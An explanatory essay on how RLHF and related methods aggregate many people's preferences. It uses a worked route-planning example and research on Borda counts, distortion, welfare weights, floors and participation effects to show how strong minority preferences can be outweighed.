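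The model can have the same total impact as a random labeller without copying the labellers on each query. Suppose a third of queries are about the shortcut, a third about the bridge, and a third about trips where the shortcut leads to the east bridge. The labels favour the first option 59%, 73% and 64% of the time. A model with two parameters cannot match all three numbers, and the fitted model chooses the first option 53%, 67% and 70% of the time. It takes the shortcut too rarely on the first kind of query and too often on the third, but its total impact is the same.

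This is why each kind of query must be as common in training as in use. If the third kind made up most real queries, the app would send more cars past Ann's house than a random labeller would. The result also assumes that training has run until the fit stops improving, without a penalty on large parameters, because a penalty pulls the app's impact towards that of a coin toss.

A further condition, which matters more in practice, is that the deployed model must choose with the fitted probabilities, taking the shortcut 59% of the time. If the company instead had the app always pick the route with the higher fitted score, it would always take the shortcut, and welfare would be −1.25 for Ann and 0.75 for each driver. Training a language model to produce high-scoring answers pushes it toward always choosing the highest-scoring one, so its impact could be more extreme than that of a random labeller.

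### Weights from the labelling pool

If each labeller's share of the labels is the same for every kind of query, the trained model's impact is a weighted average of the impacts that models fitted to each person separately would have. Each person's weight is their share of the labels, so someone who answers ten times as many questions as another labeller has ten times the weight, and someone who answers none has no weight.

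| Ann's share of the labels | How often the app takes the shortcut | Ann | Ben and Cam, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | −1.03 | 0.50 |
| One third | 59% | −0.15 | 0.20 |
| One half | 44% | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| All | 0.2% | 1.61 | −0.38 |

Ann needs to provide about 43% of the labels to lower the shortcut's probability to 50%, so including her in the pool is not enough if hundreds of drivers are in it too.

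Weights can also differ between queries. If the company recruited Ann but happened to ask her only about bridges, she would have a third of the influence over bridges and none over her own street. If the company reported only how many residents took part, readers would not see this difference. To find the weights, an auditor would need to count labels by person and kind of query, including any labels the company discarded before training.

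In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models change depending on who rates the answers used to train them. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to prompts about gender, then trained separate models on equal numbers of ratings from different groups. Models trained on liberal participants' ratings scored 5.0 percentage points better than models trained on conservative participants' ratings. Models trained on White participants' ratings scored 4.7 points better than those trained on Black participants' ratings, and models trained on women's ratings scored 3.4 points better than those trained on men's. The scores measured emotional awareness or toxicity, depending on the comparison.

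These differences don't show that the first three groups are better judges, because people disagree about what counts as toxic or emotionally aware. Members of the same group often disagreed too, so recruiting a few people from each group would not guarantee that every view in the group had a weight. Training on all the ratings, including those that disagreed with the majority, reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on the majority's rating for each answer.

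### Why strong preferences lose influence

A person's share of the labels is different from their welfare weight. With equal welfare weights, Ann's −6 outweighs the drivers' combined 4, so the app should avoid her street. But if each person instead had an equal share of the labels, the app would take the shortcut.

The logistic function causes the difference because it flattens out for strong preferences. Ann's probability of choosing the shortcut is about 50 percentage points below an even chance, and each driver's is about 38 points above it. Her stake in the shortcut is three times Ben's, but her effect on the pooled labels is only 1.3 times his. If the traffic were ten times worse for her, at −60, the shortcut's share of the labels would fall only from 58.8% to 58.7%. The shortcut gets most of the labels once each driver values it at about 1.1, whereas a sum of utilities would favour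 it only if each driver valued it above 3.

More consistent labellers make this worse. If all three always chose the option they preferred, the shortcut would win two thirds of the labels, whatever the size of Ann's loss, and her welfare would be −0.25. If everyone chose with a tenth of their present precision, the shortcut would win only 48% of the labels, and the app would correctly lean against it, but only slightly. This is because the logistic function is nearly straight close to zero, so noisy choices preserve more information about how much people care.

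This also gives Ann's answers some room to influence the result by exaggeration, as long as labellers waver.

Collecting more labels of the same kind would not solve the problem. Suppose another town has three residents who each value the shortcut at 0.356 and the east bridge at 1. Their pooled labels would favour the shortcut 58.8% of the time and the east bridge 73% of the time, exactly as in Ann's town. But the shortcut's total value is 1.07 in their town, where it is the right choice, and −2 in Ann's. No method that uses only these anonymous labels can tell the towns apart. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves in general that anonymous comparisons cannot reveal people's average reward when their preferences differ.

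Shirali and colleagues also study how much a company would gain by recording who gave each label. They focus on direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model first. Linking each comparison to one other comparison by the same person is enough for a partial correction. If every type of user answers every comparison, there is a training objective that finds the right model given enough data. But it uses only the comparisons on which all types agree, and they prove that no objective of this kind can use the rest. They conclude that a company that wants to use all its data would have to fit separate reward models for different people, which requires more computation and storage.

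### What training balances

Training stops when the model's errors cancel out, but welfare is highest under a different condition. Wojtowicz and colleagues compare the two by calculating how average welfare would change if the company gave slightly more weight to one training source, meaning one person's answers to one kind of query. The effect is the difference between that person's probability of choosing the first option and the model's, multiplied by how much average welfare changes when the model shifts on that kind of query. In the two-issue example, the second factor is the average preference, which is −2/3 for the shortcut and 1 for the east bridge.

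| Training source | Difference from the model | Effect on average welfare per unit of added weight |
|---|---|---|
| Ann on the shortcut | 0.002 − 0.588 | 0.39 |
| Ben on the shortcut | 0.881 − 0.588 | −0.20 |
| Cam on the shortcut | 0.881 − 0.588 | −0.20 |
| Each person on the bridge | 0.731 − 0.731 | 0 |

These effects average to zero over the training data. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this always happens after RLHF if people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model. Moving 1% of the training weight to Ann's answers about the shortcut would still raise average welfare from 0.086 to about 0.090.

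If the company had weighted its sources to maximise welfare, the effect would be zero for every source still in use, because the company would have given more weight to any source with a positive effect. In this example, all the labels on the shortcut would come from Ann. The sum of welfare would rise from 0.26 to 0.84, about two thirds of the optimum. Reweighting can't achieve the rest because all three labellers waver about the bridge, and it can't make the model more decisive than the most decisive labeller.

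Changing the mix of questions is a weaker remedy than changing how much weight each person gets. If everyone's labels count equally, at most one pattern of behaviour can match all the label frequencies exactly, however often the company asks each question. Asking twice as many questions about the shortcut would still produce an app that takes it 59% of the time. To protect Ann, the company has to know which labels are hers and choose people's weights deliberately.

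### Three or more options and the Borda count

The model gives the higher score to whichever of two routes wins more comparisons, but when there are more than two, the result also depends on which routes the company compares. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) connects RLHF with the Borda count, an old voting rule that gives an option a point each time a voter ranks it above another option. The paper's version for noisy comparisons scores an option by the average probability that people prefer it to another option.

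Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted reward model ranks options by their Borda count if there is unlimited data, the company picks pairs uniformly at random, and the model can give any option any score. Rajkumar and Agarwal had explored similar results in 2014. Siththaranjan and colleagues added hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the model's data, such as who is answering.

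In their example, a company trains a chatbot to help school students apply to college. Most of its customers have high incomes and prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Training therefore makes the chatbot mention the grant less often, which slightly helps most users but greatly harms low-income students. Income is the hidden context. As in Ann's case, a small loss to the majority could have prevented a much larger loss to a few.

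The Borda count also explains other odd results. Shirali and colleagues imagine three equally common types of reader judging summaries. One type strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and the third slightly prefers medium ones. Long and short summaries each have an average reward of 4/3, and medium ones have 1. But medium summaries win 50.3% of their comparisons against each of the others, because readers with strong preferences have little more influence than readers with weak ones. DPO would therefore favour medium summaries, even though they have the lowest average reward.

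The company's choice of comparisons can also decide the winner. In another of their examples, two equally common types of user give three answers these rewards:

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

Answer 2 has the highest average reward. If answer 3 makes up 2% of the answers that the company samples for comparison, DPO also ranks answer 2 above answer 1. If answer 3 makes up 4%, the order reverses, because answer 1 does better against answer 3 than answer 2 does. This reversal happens without any change in people's preferences, and even an infinite amount of data would not prevent it.

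Shirali and colleagues found the same pattern in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle. They used the answers to estimate rewards for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else. The Borda count ranked the third of the four answers first, though each group ranked it second or third, while the average reward was highest for "not at all likely". A modest change in how often each answer appeared in comparisons changed the Borda winner. The average depends on how the researchers inferred rewards from survey answers, so the result is stronger evidence that the two rules differ than that either rule identifies what Americans want.

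### When the model overrides agreement

Disagreement about one question can distort a model's behaviour on another, even if everyone agrees on the second. Suppose half the app's training queries are about the shortcut and half are about delivery rounds. A delivery van can either go down Ann's street three times and cross the east bridge, or use the main road and cross the west bridge. Ann always rejects the first route and the drivers nearly always choose it, so it gets 67% of the labels.

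To match the 59% on ordinary trips, the model gives the shortcut a score of 0.356. With that score, three passes along the shortcut would make the delivery round win 74% of the time, even without the bridge. The model can match the lower figure of 67% only by giving the east bridge a negative score. The app will therefore choose the east bridge only 41% of the time on queries about the bridge alone, although Ann, Ben and Cam all prefer it. If 1% of the training queries were about the bridge alone, the figure would still be only about 46%. The app's impact would nevertheless equal that of a random labeller, because the app would compensate by choosing the east bridge slightly too often on delivery rounds.

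The app therefore violates Pareto optimality, Arrow's requirement that the group prefer one option to another whenever every member does. A second requirement, pairwise majority consistency, applies when the majority's preferences on all pairs form a single ranking. The rule should then produce that ranking if the model can represent it.

Ge and colleagues prove that RLHF with linear rewards can violate both requirements. They assume that people's preferences are linear and that the company has everyone's full ranking of the options. The result covers a broad class of training objectives that penalise a model more the further its scores are from people's choices, including the usual one for RLHF. Nasipuri and colleagues report that the proof contains an incorrect parameter value but that correcting it does not change the result.

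The linear model is part of the cause. If a reward model can give any option any score, RLHF follows the Borda count, which satisfies Pareto optimality under the standard conditions but not majority consistency. A linear model can produce only some combinations of scores. Hollender and Kraiczy explain that this restriction matters when people disagree. When two groups want opposite things, a large score difference fits one group's choices well and the other's very badly, so training keeps the scores small. This has much the same effect as the explicit limit on parameter size discussed earlier, which can lead a model to get a small difference wrong.

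A more flexible model does not necessarily solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy show that both requirements can still fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree. Pareto optimality can also fail for neural networks with one hidden layer of fixed width and suitably bounded parameters. These results show that bad cases exist, but not how common they are.

Changing which options people compare helps more. Under some further assumptions, a linear model satisfies Pareto optimality if the differences between options are all the same size and point equally often in every direction of the feature space. In the delivery example, this would mean asking about the bridge alone as often as about the shortcut. Real questions will rarely be so evenly spread, and majority consistency can fail even when they are.

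Another remedy is to replace the training rule. Ge and colleagues found that any rule based only on which option the majority prefers in each pair can violate Pareto optimality when the output has to be linear. They designed a rule that satisfies both requirements. It ranks options roughly by how many others they beat in a majority vote, but follows unanimous preferences and allows only rankings that a linear model can produce. Nasipuri and colleagues instead adjust individual scores and train the linear part to need as few adjustments as possible. On a dataset of real preferences about deliberation, this linear part violated the two requirements 16% less often than standard training did.

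None of these remedies would help Ann with the shortcut. She disagrees with the drivers about it, so Pareto optimality does not apply, and majority consistency favours the drivers.

### Distortion

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average utility a training method can lose by learning only from comparisons. For a given population, they divide the highest average utility that any permitted model could achieve by the average utility of the model that the method produces. The method's distortion is the largest this ratio can be across all populations. A distortion of 1 means that the method always achieves the highest possible average utility, and a distortion of 2 means that people may get only half of it.

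The analysis assumes that every person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, and that the number of comparisons is unlimited. It covers one prompt at a time. The parameter β measures how consistently people choose. At β = 5, for example, someone comparing the best possible option with the worst picks the best 99.3% of the time.

Some loss is unavoidable if each person gives only one comparison. Gölz and colleagues prove that every method then has a distortion of at least

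(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

This is about 1.1 at β = 1 and 2.5 at β = 5, and it is close to β/2 for large β. The loss grows as people choose more consistently because consistent choices reveal less about how strongly people feel. Ann's influence shrinks for the same reason.

Developers usually require the trained model to stay close to the model they started from, because a model that strays too far may exploit errors in the reward scores. Gölz and colleagues find that this requirement greatly affects some methods. Nash learning from human feedback is one method that still performs well under it. It treats training as a game in which two players each propose a mixture of answers, and the payoff depends on whose answers people prefer. The trained model uses a mixture that no other mixture can beat on average.

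| Method | No requirement to stay close | Required to stay close to the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | At least about β, at most proportional to β² | Can grow exponentially with β |
| DPO | Same as RLHF | Same as RLHF |
| Nash learning | About β/2 | About β/2 |

The figures for large β hold when the company draws the two options in each comparison independently. If the draws are correlated, RLHF's distortion has no upper limit in the second case. The results for DPO assume that the model is flexible enough to represent any mixture of answers, which makes DPO and RLHF equivalent.

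Nash learning is therefore the safest of the three methods by this measure, but it would not protect Ann. With two routes and no requirement to stay close to an earlier model, it always picks the route that wins more than half of the comparisons, in this case the shortcut. After rescaling, the main road is worth 1 to Ann and 0 to each driver, and the shortcut is worth 0 to Ann and 1/3 to each driver. The average utility is then 1/3 on the main road and 2/9 on the shortcut. The ratio between them is 1.5, well within the limit of about 3 for people this consistent.

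A ratio also depends on where zero is. If we added 0.5 to everyone's utility on both routes and then rescaled to the range from 0 to 1, the ratio would be closer to 1, though Ann would lose just as much relative to the drivers. Distortion is useful for comparing methods on the same scale, but it can't replace calculating what happens to each person.

### Distortion by group

An average over the whole population can look good while one group does badly. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the analysis to groups that the designer lists in advance. Its method trains a single system whose distortion approaches the best possible limit for every listed group, even if the groups overlap. The method needs only one comparison from each person, but the total sample must be larger when groups are small. If nearly all members of a group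 have the same favourite answer and the system is free to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1.

Using people's ratings of four coffees, Brodkey and colleagues simulated one comparison per person for training and measured the results on held-out ratings. The average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. They ran a second study on six chatbot answers, but a language model generated the ratings.

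The method gives different answers to different groups, so the system must know which groups a person belongs to, both in training and in use. Suppose half the users get a utility of 1 from the first of two answers and 0 from the second, and the other half have the opposite preferences. If everyone gets the same mixture of answers, the average utility is 0.5, but a system that knows each user's group can give everyone a utility of 1. A chatbot can do this when each person reads only their own answer. But if Ben wants cars sent down Ann's street and Ann doesn't, a route planner can't satisfy both, so the company still has to choose how much each person's preferences count in such decisions.

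## Choosing weights and setting limits on harm

Wojtowicz and colleagues combine everyone's welfare in a weighted sum. The company could instead multiply everyone's welfare together, or consider only whoever is worst off. Harsanyi's theorem is the best-known argument for adding, but it doesn't determine which weights the company should use.

### Harsanyi's theorem

By 1955, many economists had stopped treating social welfare as a sum of individual utilities. Abram Bergson had proposed replacing the sum with any mathematical function of economic and social facts that suited a person's own ethical judgements. That year, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, Harsanyi argued that a few modest requirements rule out nearly all of those functions.

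The requirements concern lotteries, meaning outcomes with probabilities attached. An app that takes the shortcut 25% of the time gives everyone a lottery. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out three premises:

1. Each person's ranking of lotteries satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory. Roughly, the ranking is complete and consistent, and a preference for one lottery over another survives when both are mixed with the same third lottery.
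2. The overall ranking, which orders lotteries by how good they are for everyone taken together, satisfies the same axioms.
3. If one lottery is at least as good as another for every person, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for somebody, it is better overall.

When a ranking satisfies the axioms, we can assign a number to each outcome so that the better lottery always has the higher average. Economists call these numbers von Neumann-Morgenstern (VNM) utilities. Harsanyi proved that the overall ranking must match a sum of individual VNM utilities.

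The overall value of a lottery is an average over its outcomes, and so is each person's utility. Under the third premise, overall value depends only on the individual utilities, so the rule for combining them must produce the same result whether we average before or after applying it.

Taking the lowest utility fails this test. Suppose Ann gets 1 and Ben gets 0 in one outcome, and the reverse in another. The lowest utility is 0 in both outcomes, so the average of the two lowest utilities is 0. But an even lottery between the outcomes gives each person an expected utility of 0.5, so the lowest is 0.5. Apart from an added constant, only a weighted sum always passes the test.

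Suppose the two outcomes in this example are giving the only available kidney to Ann and giving it to Ben, and both are equally good. The premises then imply that tossing a coin is no better than giving the kidney to Ann. Many people would object that the coin toss is better because it gives Ben a chance. Greaves cites the economists Peter Diamond and Amartya Sen among those who question whether expected utility axioms are appropriate for an overall ranking.

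The third premise is also open to doubt when people disagree about facts. Ann might support a new junction because she expects less traffic past her house, and Ben might support it because he expects more cars to get through. They agree only because at least one of them is wrong about the traffic. Greaves reports Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont's argument that people have authority over their own tastes, but their beliefs about facts deserve less deference.

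### Utility and well-being

Utilitarians believe that overall good is the sum of people's well-being. Sen and the economist John Weymark object that Harsanyi's theorem adds up VNM utilities, which may not be the same as well-being.

Suppose Ann is indifferent between quiet after midnight for certain and a gamble with equal chances of silence all night and noise all night. Her VNM utility for quiet after midnight is then halfway between her utilities for a silent night and a noisy one. But if she dislikes risk, quiet after midnight might bring her only a third of the benefit of a silent night, and she might rate it as highly as the gamble only because it is certain. If everyone were cautious in this way, adding up VNM utilities would favour people who are badly off more than adding up well-being would. The result would be closer to prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they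 go to people who are worse off.

Greaves defends Harsanyi by questioning whether there is any fact about the "third". She argues that before decision theory existed, words such as "well-being" didn't refer to one numerical scale. People could tell which of two nights was better for Ann, but not how the size of that difference compared with another. Harsanyi proposed a way to fix the scale, then showed that overall good is a sum on that scale. On this account, his critics are arguing about the meaning of a word. Greaves acknowledges that most writers on the subject have sided with the critics.

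The company also faces a measurement problem that this debate doesn't cover. VNM utilities come from choices between lotteries, but the company estimates Ann's utilities from how consistently she picks one route over another. Wojtowicz and colleagues use these utilities both to predict her choices and to average over the app's random behaviour. Their framework therefore treats a 12% chance of traffic as exactly 12% as harmful as certain traffic, and Ann may see it differently.

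The theorem permits any positive weights, so it doesn't settle which ones to use. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights. He imagined an observer who has an equal chance of being any member of society, and argued that this observer would choose the highest average utility. The philosopher John Rawls imagined a similar choice but thought people would protect themselves against the worst position. In the two-issue example, Harsanyi's observer would choose the utilitarian optimum, which has an average welfare of 0.417.

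### What strength of preference is worth

A weighted sum requires the company to know how strongly people feel. Measuring this is expensive, so it helps to know how useful a rough estimate would be. Abramowitz, Anshelevich and Zhu (2019) study this for elections in *Awareness of Voter Passion Greatly Improves the Distortion of Metric Social Choice*. They treat voters and candidates as points in a space, and measure how bad the result is for a voter by the voter's distance to the winner. The strength of a voter's preference between two candidates is the distance to the rejected candidate divided by the distance to the preferred one.

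Suppose the shortcut costs Ann 7 and the main road costs her 1, while the shortcut costs each driver 3 and the main road costs each driver 5. The strength of a preference is the higher cost divided by the lower one, so Ann's is 7 and each driver's is about 1.7. Asking each person whether their ratio is above 2.4 would distinguish Ann from the drivers with a single yes-or-no question.

Abramowitz and colleagues calculate the distortion, which here compares the total cost with the lowest possible total.

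| What the voting rule can use | Two candidates | Three or more |
|---|---|---|
| Rankings | 3 | 4.24 |
| Rankings and one yes-or-no answer about strength | 1.83 | 3.35 |
| Exact strengths | 1.41 | 2 |

With two candidates, the one extra answer achieves most of what exact strengths would. With three or more, its advantage has not lasted, because newer rules reach a distortion of 3 from rankings alone, as Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang (2023) report in *Distortion Under Public-Spirited Voting*. A rule for two candidates that counts only people whose strength is at least 2 guarantees a distortion of 2, so knowing who feels strongly limits the worst case better than knowing which side everyone is on.

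These guarantees depend on costs behaving like distances. Nobody can be close to two candidates who are far apart, so a voter who hardly cares which one wins must be far from both. The model therefore excludes thousands of drivers who would be content with either route, but Ann's main problem is a large, nearly indifferent majority like this. Abramowitz and colleagues also assume that people report the strength of their preferences honestly.

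### Sharing influence in a food charity

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) let people with different roles design an algorithm together. They worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit whose volunteers carry donated food to organisations that need it. The algorithm decides which organisation gets each donation, and so how far a volunteer drives. Sending food to the nearest organisation saves driving, but poorer areas may get less.

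The participants were donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the charity's own staff. Each built a model of how they would choose. Wojtowicz and colleagues later used data in which 19 participants each made 45 choices between recipients described by seven features, such as distance, poverty and the time since the last donation. When a donation comes in, every participant's model ranks the possible recipients, and the Borda count combines the rankings. Staff then see the recommendations with an explanation.

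When tested on past donations, the resulting algorithm shared food more equitably than the human dispatchers had, without losing efficiency. Participants trusted it and thought it was fair. Building the models also helped expose inconsistencies in how the managers made decisions. These results are encouraging, but people who helped design an algorithm may think better of it than people who did not.

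The people who eat the food were not a separate group, so the organisations that feed them represented their interests. These people probably have the most to lose from a bad match, while a donor may hardly notice which organisation receives the food. Giving every group a voice therefore does not necessarily give the most influence to those with the largest stakes.

The Borda count adds another difficulty because it works from rankings. With two routes, it gives the same result as a majority vote, so it would send cars down Ann's street. The company could correct this by weighting the groups. If residents and drivers each had half of the total weight, Ann's vote would count as much as Ben's and Cam's together, and the routes would tie. Any larger share for residents would keep the cars on the main road.

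These group weights stop a group from winning just because more of its members took part. But they give Ann the same weight as Dana, who lives at the quiet end of the same street.

### Need, outcome and improvement

There are other reasons for giving people unequal weights. In *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (Das, 2022), Das points out that institutions that allocate organs, shelter places or emergency care often don't follow any of the economist's standard rules. Some help whoever is in the greatest need. Others choose whoever will be best off afterwards, or whoever will improve the most. Here is how these principles would allocate one kidney, using invented welfare scores:

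| Patient | Without the kidney | With the kidney | Improvement | Chosen for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eve | 1 | 4 | 3 | Greatest need |
| Finn | 3 | 8 | 5 | Greatest improvement |
| Gus | 6 | 9 | 3 | Best outcome |

Adding up welfare with equal weights gives the kidney to Finn. A designer who wants to favour need can increase Eve's weight, and she gets the kidney once her weight is more than five thirds of his. To judge need, the designer has to know how well off each patient is to begin with. The impact vector doesn't include this, because it records only what the algorithm's choices change.

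According to Das, organ waiting lists commonly give priority to sicker patients, even though operating earlier on less ill patients might produce better results overall. Passing over the sickest would make people feel that society could abandon them too. A designer who looked only at the improvement to each patient would miss this effect.

### Welfare floors

Weights affect the balance between people, but they don't guarantee anything to anyone. At the utilitarian optimum of the two-issue example, Ben and Cam each have a welfare of −0.25, and nothing in the sum would stop the figure from being −25. A floor is a minimum that the algorithm must provide. The company looks for the highest weighted sum among the impacts that satisfy

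θ_n·ψ ≥ b_n for every person *n*

The left side is the person's welfare, and b_n is the floor. Each floor is a linear constraint, which removes everything on one side of a straight line in a graph of the impact space. The company can therefore still use standard methods to find the best remaining point.

Suppose everyone has a floor of zero, so nobody may do worse than under a coin toss. Ben's preference vector is (2, 1), so twice the shortcut entry plus the bridge entry must be at least zero. If the app always uses the east bridge, the bridge entry is 1/4, so the shortcut entry must be at least −1/8. The optimum moves along the top edge of the square from (−1/4, 1/4) to (−1/8, 1/4), where the app takes the shortcut a quarter of the time.

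| Rule | Shortcut taken | Ann | Ben and Cam, each | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No floor | 0% | 1.75 | −0.25 | 0.417 |
| Nobody loses more than a tenth of their best case | 17.5% | 1.23 | −0.08 | 0.358 |
| Floor of zero | 25% | 1 | 0 | 0.333 |
| Highest possible floor | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

One practical advantage of a floor of zero is that it can always be satisfied, because a coin toss gives everyone exactly zero. Another is that the company doesn't have to compare one person's utility with another's. Making Ben's preference vector ten times as long wouldn't change which impacts give him positive or negative welfare. A floor set as a fraction of someone's own best case doesn't require this comparison either. The lengths of the preference vectors still matter when choosing among the impacts that satisfy the floors.

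Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a floor works like extra weight for the person it protects. The constrained optimum also maximises an ordinary weighted sum in which each person's weight is w_n + η_n, where w_n is their original weight and η_n is zero unless they are exactly at their floor. In the example, the original weights are 1/3 each. Ben and Cam are at their floors and can each get an extra 1/6, which raises their weights to 1/2. The total value of the shortcut is then −6 × 1/3 + 2 × 1/2 + 2 × 1/2 = 0.

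With these new weights, the group is indifferent to the shortcut, so every point along the top edge has the same weighted sum, and the weights alone don't identify the right one. If the company multiplied the new average preference by a large number and used the result as the model's setting, the app would decide whether to take the shortcut at random, with even odds. That would satisfy the floors but leave Ann 0.75 worse off than necessary. The company should instead start from the impact it wants and work out the setting that produces it.

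We can also use the extra weights to calculate how much raising a floor lowers average welfare. Ben's and Cam's extra weights add up to 1/3, so raising both of their floors by 0.1 lowers average welfare by about 0.033. Ann loses 0.3 so that Ben and Cam can gain 0.1 each.

### Protecting whoever does worst

If the company keeps raising a common floor on welfare, it eventually reaches the highest floor it can meet. The impact that meets this floor is the max-min solution, which makes the lowest welfare as high as possible. In the example, it is (0, 1/4), where all three have a welfare of 0.25.

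This is an odd result for a rule meant to protect the vulnerable, even though it looks fair. Ann loses 1.5 compared with the utilitarian optimum so that the two drivers can gain 0.5 each, and cars now pass her house in half of all shortcut queries. This happens because the calculation compares each person's outcome with what they would get from a coin toss, which would already be terrible for Ann. Keeping cars off her street therefore counts as a large gain to her, and the drivers appear to be the ones who need help.

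The baseline could instead be the situation before the app, when all cars stayed on the main road and half used each bridge. The utilitarian optimum leaves everyone 0.25 better off than before. No other impact gives the worst-off person more, so this optimum is also the max-min solution, and a floor of zero changes nothing. The company should choose and defend its baseline before setting any floors, since the baseline decides whether the floors protect Ann or the drivers.

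Rawls was concerned with people's overall position in society, so neither baseline quite matches what he had in mind. Someone who gains little from a navigation app may be well off in every other way.

### Public spirit

A strict floor may be too demanding, because people often accept a small loss when it does enough good for others. Flanigan and colleagues call this public spirit and study its effect on voting. A voter with public spirit γ, a number from 0 to 1, judges each option by

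(1 − γ) × own utility + γ × average utility

In the first example, 100 voters choose between options A and B. Fifty voters get a utility of 1 from A and 0 from B, while the other fifty get 0 from A and 100 from B. If everyone votes selfishly, the result is a tie, and A might win even though B provides 100 times as much total utility. The average utility is 0.5 for A and 50 for B, so A's supporters would switch to B if their public spirit were just over 0.02.

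Ben and Cam would need much more public spirit. The shortcut is worth 2 to each of them and −2/3 on average, so they would vote for the main road only if their public spirit were above 0.75. A little public spirit corrects the worst mistakes, in which a majority with almost nothing at stake imposes a huge loss on others, but it may not be enough when the stakes are closer.

Without public spirit, no deterministic voting rule based on rankings can limit distortion. Flanigan and colleagues show that several rules can limit it if every voter has at least some public spirit. For Copeland's rule, which picks the option that beats the most others in head-to-head votes, the limit doesn't grow with the number of options. This limit weakens only by a constant factor if up to half the voters are entirely selfish. But no reasonable voting rule guarantees that more public spirit improves the result in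 every case.

Wojtowicz and colleagues turn the idea into a constraint. The algorithm may make a person worse off than at some reference point only if

(1 − γ) × the person's loss ≤ γ × the gain in average welfare

When γ is zero, nobody may lose anything, which is the same as a floor at the reference point. With a coin toss as the reference point, the example gives these results:

| Public spirit required of everyone | Shortcut taken | Ann | Ben and Cam, each | Average |
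|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 1 | 0 | 0.333 |
| 0.2 | 16% | 1.27 | −0.09 | 0.364 |
| 0.375 or more | 0% | 1.75 | −0.25 | 0.417 |

In an election, γ describes how voters actually behave, whereas in the constraint the designer chooses it on their behalf. Flanigan and colleagues ask a similar question about why an election's organiser shouldn't simply pick the option with the highest welfare. They answer that this could seem undemocratic, since voters are entitled to decide for themselves how much weight to give the common good. They would rather encourage public spirit through deliberation, in which people hear how a decision affects others, and they cite evidence that this can work. A company could follow their advice by letting Ben and Ann discuss the street before asking what losses each would accept.

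### The effect of including one more person

Dee lives beside the east bridge and has been missing from the data. The shortcut doesn't matter to her, but the traffic on the bridge keeps her awake, so her preference vector is (0, −8). At the optimum for the other three, the app always uses the east bridge, and Dee's welfare is −2.

If the company includes her with the same weight as the others, the total value of the east bridge falls from 3 to −5, and the app switches to the west bridge.

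| Person | Dee left out | Dee included | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1.75 | 1.25 | −0.5 |
| Ben | −0.25 | −0.75 | −0.5 |
| Cam | −0.25 | −0.75 | −0.5 |
| Dee | −2 | 2 | 4 |
| Sum | −0.75 | 1.75 | 2.5 |

A participation externality is the change in one person's welfare that results from including another person's preferences. Dee's participation externality on each of the others is −0.5. If the company had asked only Ben and Cam, the app would take the shortcut and each would have a welfare of 0.75, so including Ann lowers the welfare of each by 1. Ben has no effect on Ann or Cam, because the app would behave the same without him. At the utilitarian optimum, including someone affects others only if it changes a decision, which few people in a large population would do.

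The company can also limit these effects by choosing a reference impact and requiring that including Dee not reduce the average welfare of everyone else by more than a set amount relative to that reference. Suppose the reference is how the app would behave without her. If the limit is 0.25, the app tosses a coin to choose between the bridges, Dee has a welfare of zero, and each of the others loses 0.25. If the limit is zero, the app always uses the east bridge and Dee's welfare is −2, as it would be if she were not included.

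A limit of zero is less restrictive when the reference is a coin toss. The app then uses the east bridge one time in six, Dee gets 1.33, and the gains and losses of the other three add up to zero. Ben and Cam are each still below zero because the limit applies only to the average.

According to Wojtowicz and colleagues, limits of this kind have the opposite effect to floors. A floor adds to the weight of the person it protects. A limit on Dee's externality keeps her original weight but raises everybody else's, so her relative influence falls. Her externality is negative only because the calculation starts from an app that left out her preferences. She sends no cars anywhere, and the others had their convenient bridge at her expense, so the limit does not protect them from harm that she causes.

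Including Dee also changes the effect of floors. Suppose all four people have a floor of zero. Dee's floor prevents the app from using the east bridge more than half the time. The app must then take the shortcut at least half the time to keep Ben and Cam from losing, and at most half the time to keep Ann from losing. It can meet all four floors only by tossing a coin for every decision, so nobody gains anything. If each person could instead lose up to 0.25, the app would avoid the east bridge completely and toss a coin only for the shortcut. Dee would gain 2, the others would each lose 0.25, and the sum would rise from zero to 1.25. In a large and varied population, permitting small losses may allow a much larger total gain.

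Setting floors for groups is another way to relax them, but it can hide serious harm to individuals. Suppose residents as a group and drivers as a group must each do at least as well as under a coin toss. The best impact that satisfies both floors avoids the east bridge and takes the shortcut 75% of the time. Residents gain 0.5 on average, but Dee gains 2 and Ann loses 1.

### Who should set weights and floors

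Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that these choices concentrate power in whoever makes them. As a warning, Das cites a Seattle committee that decided in the 1960s which patients would receive dialysis. It relied heavily on judgements of social worth that reflected its members' own values and biases. Publishing exact weights would have made those judgements easier to challenge but no fairer.

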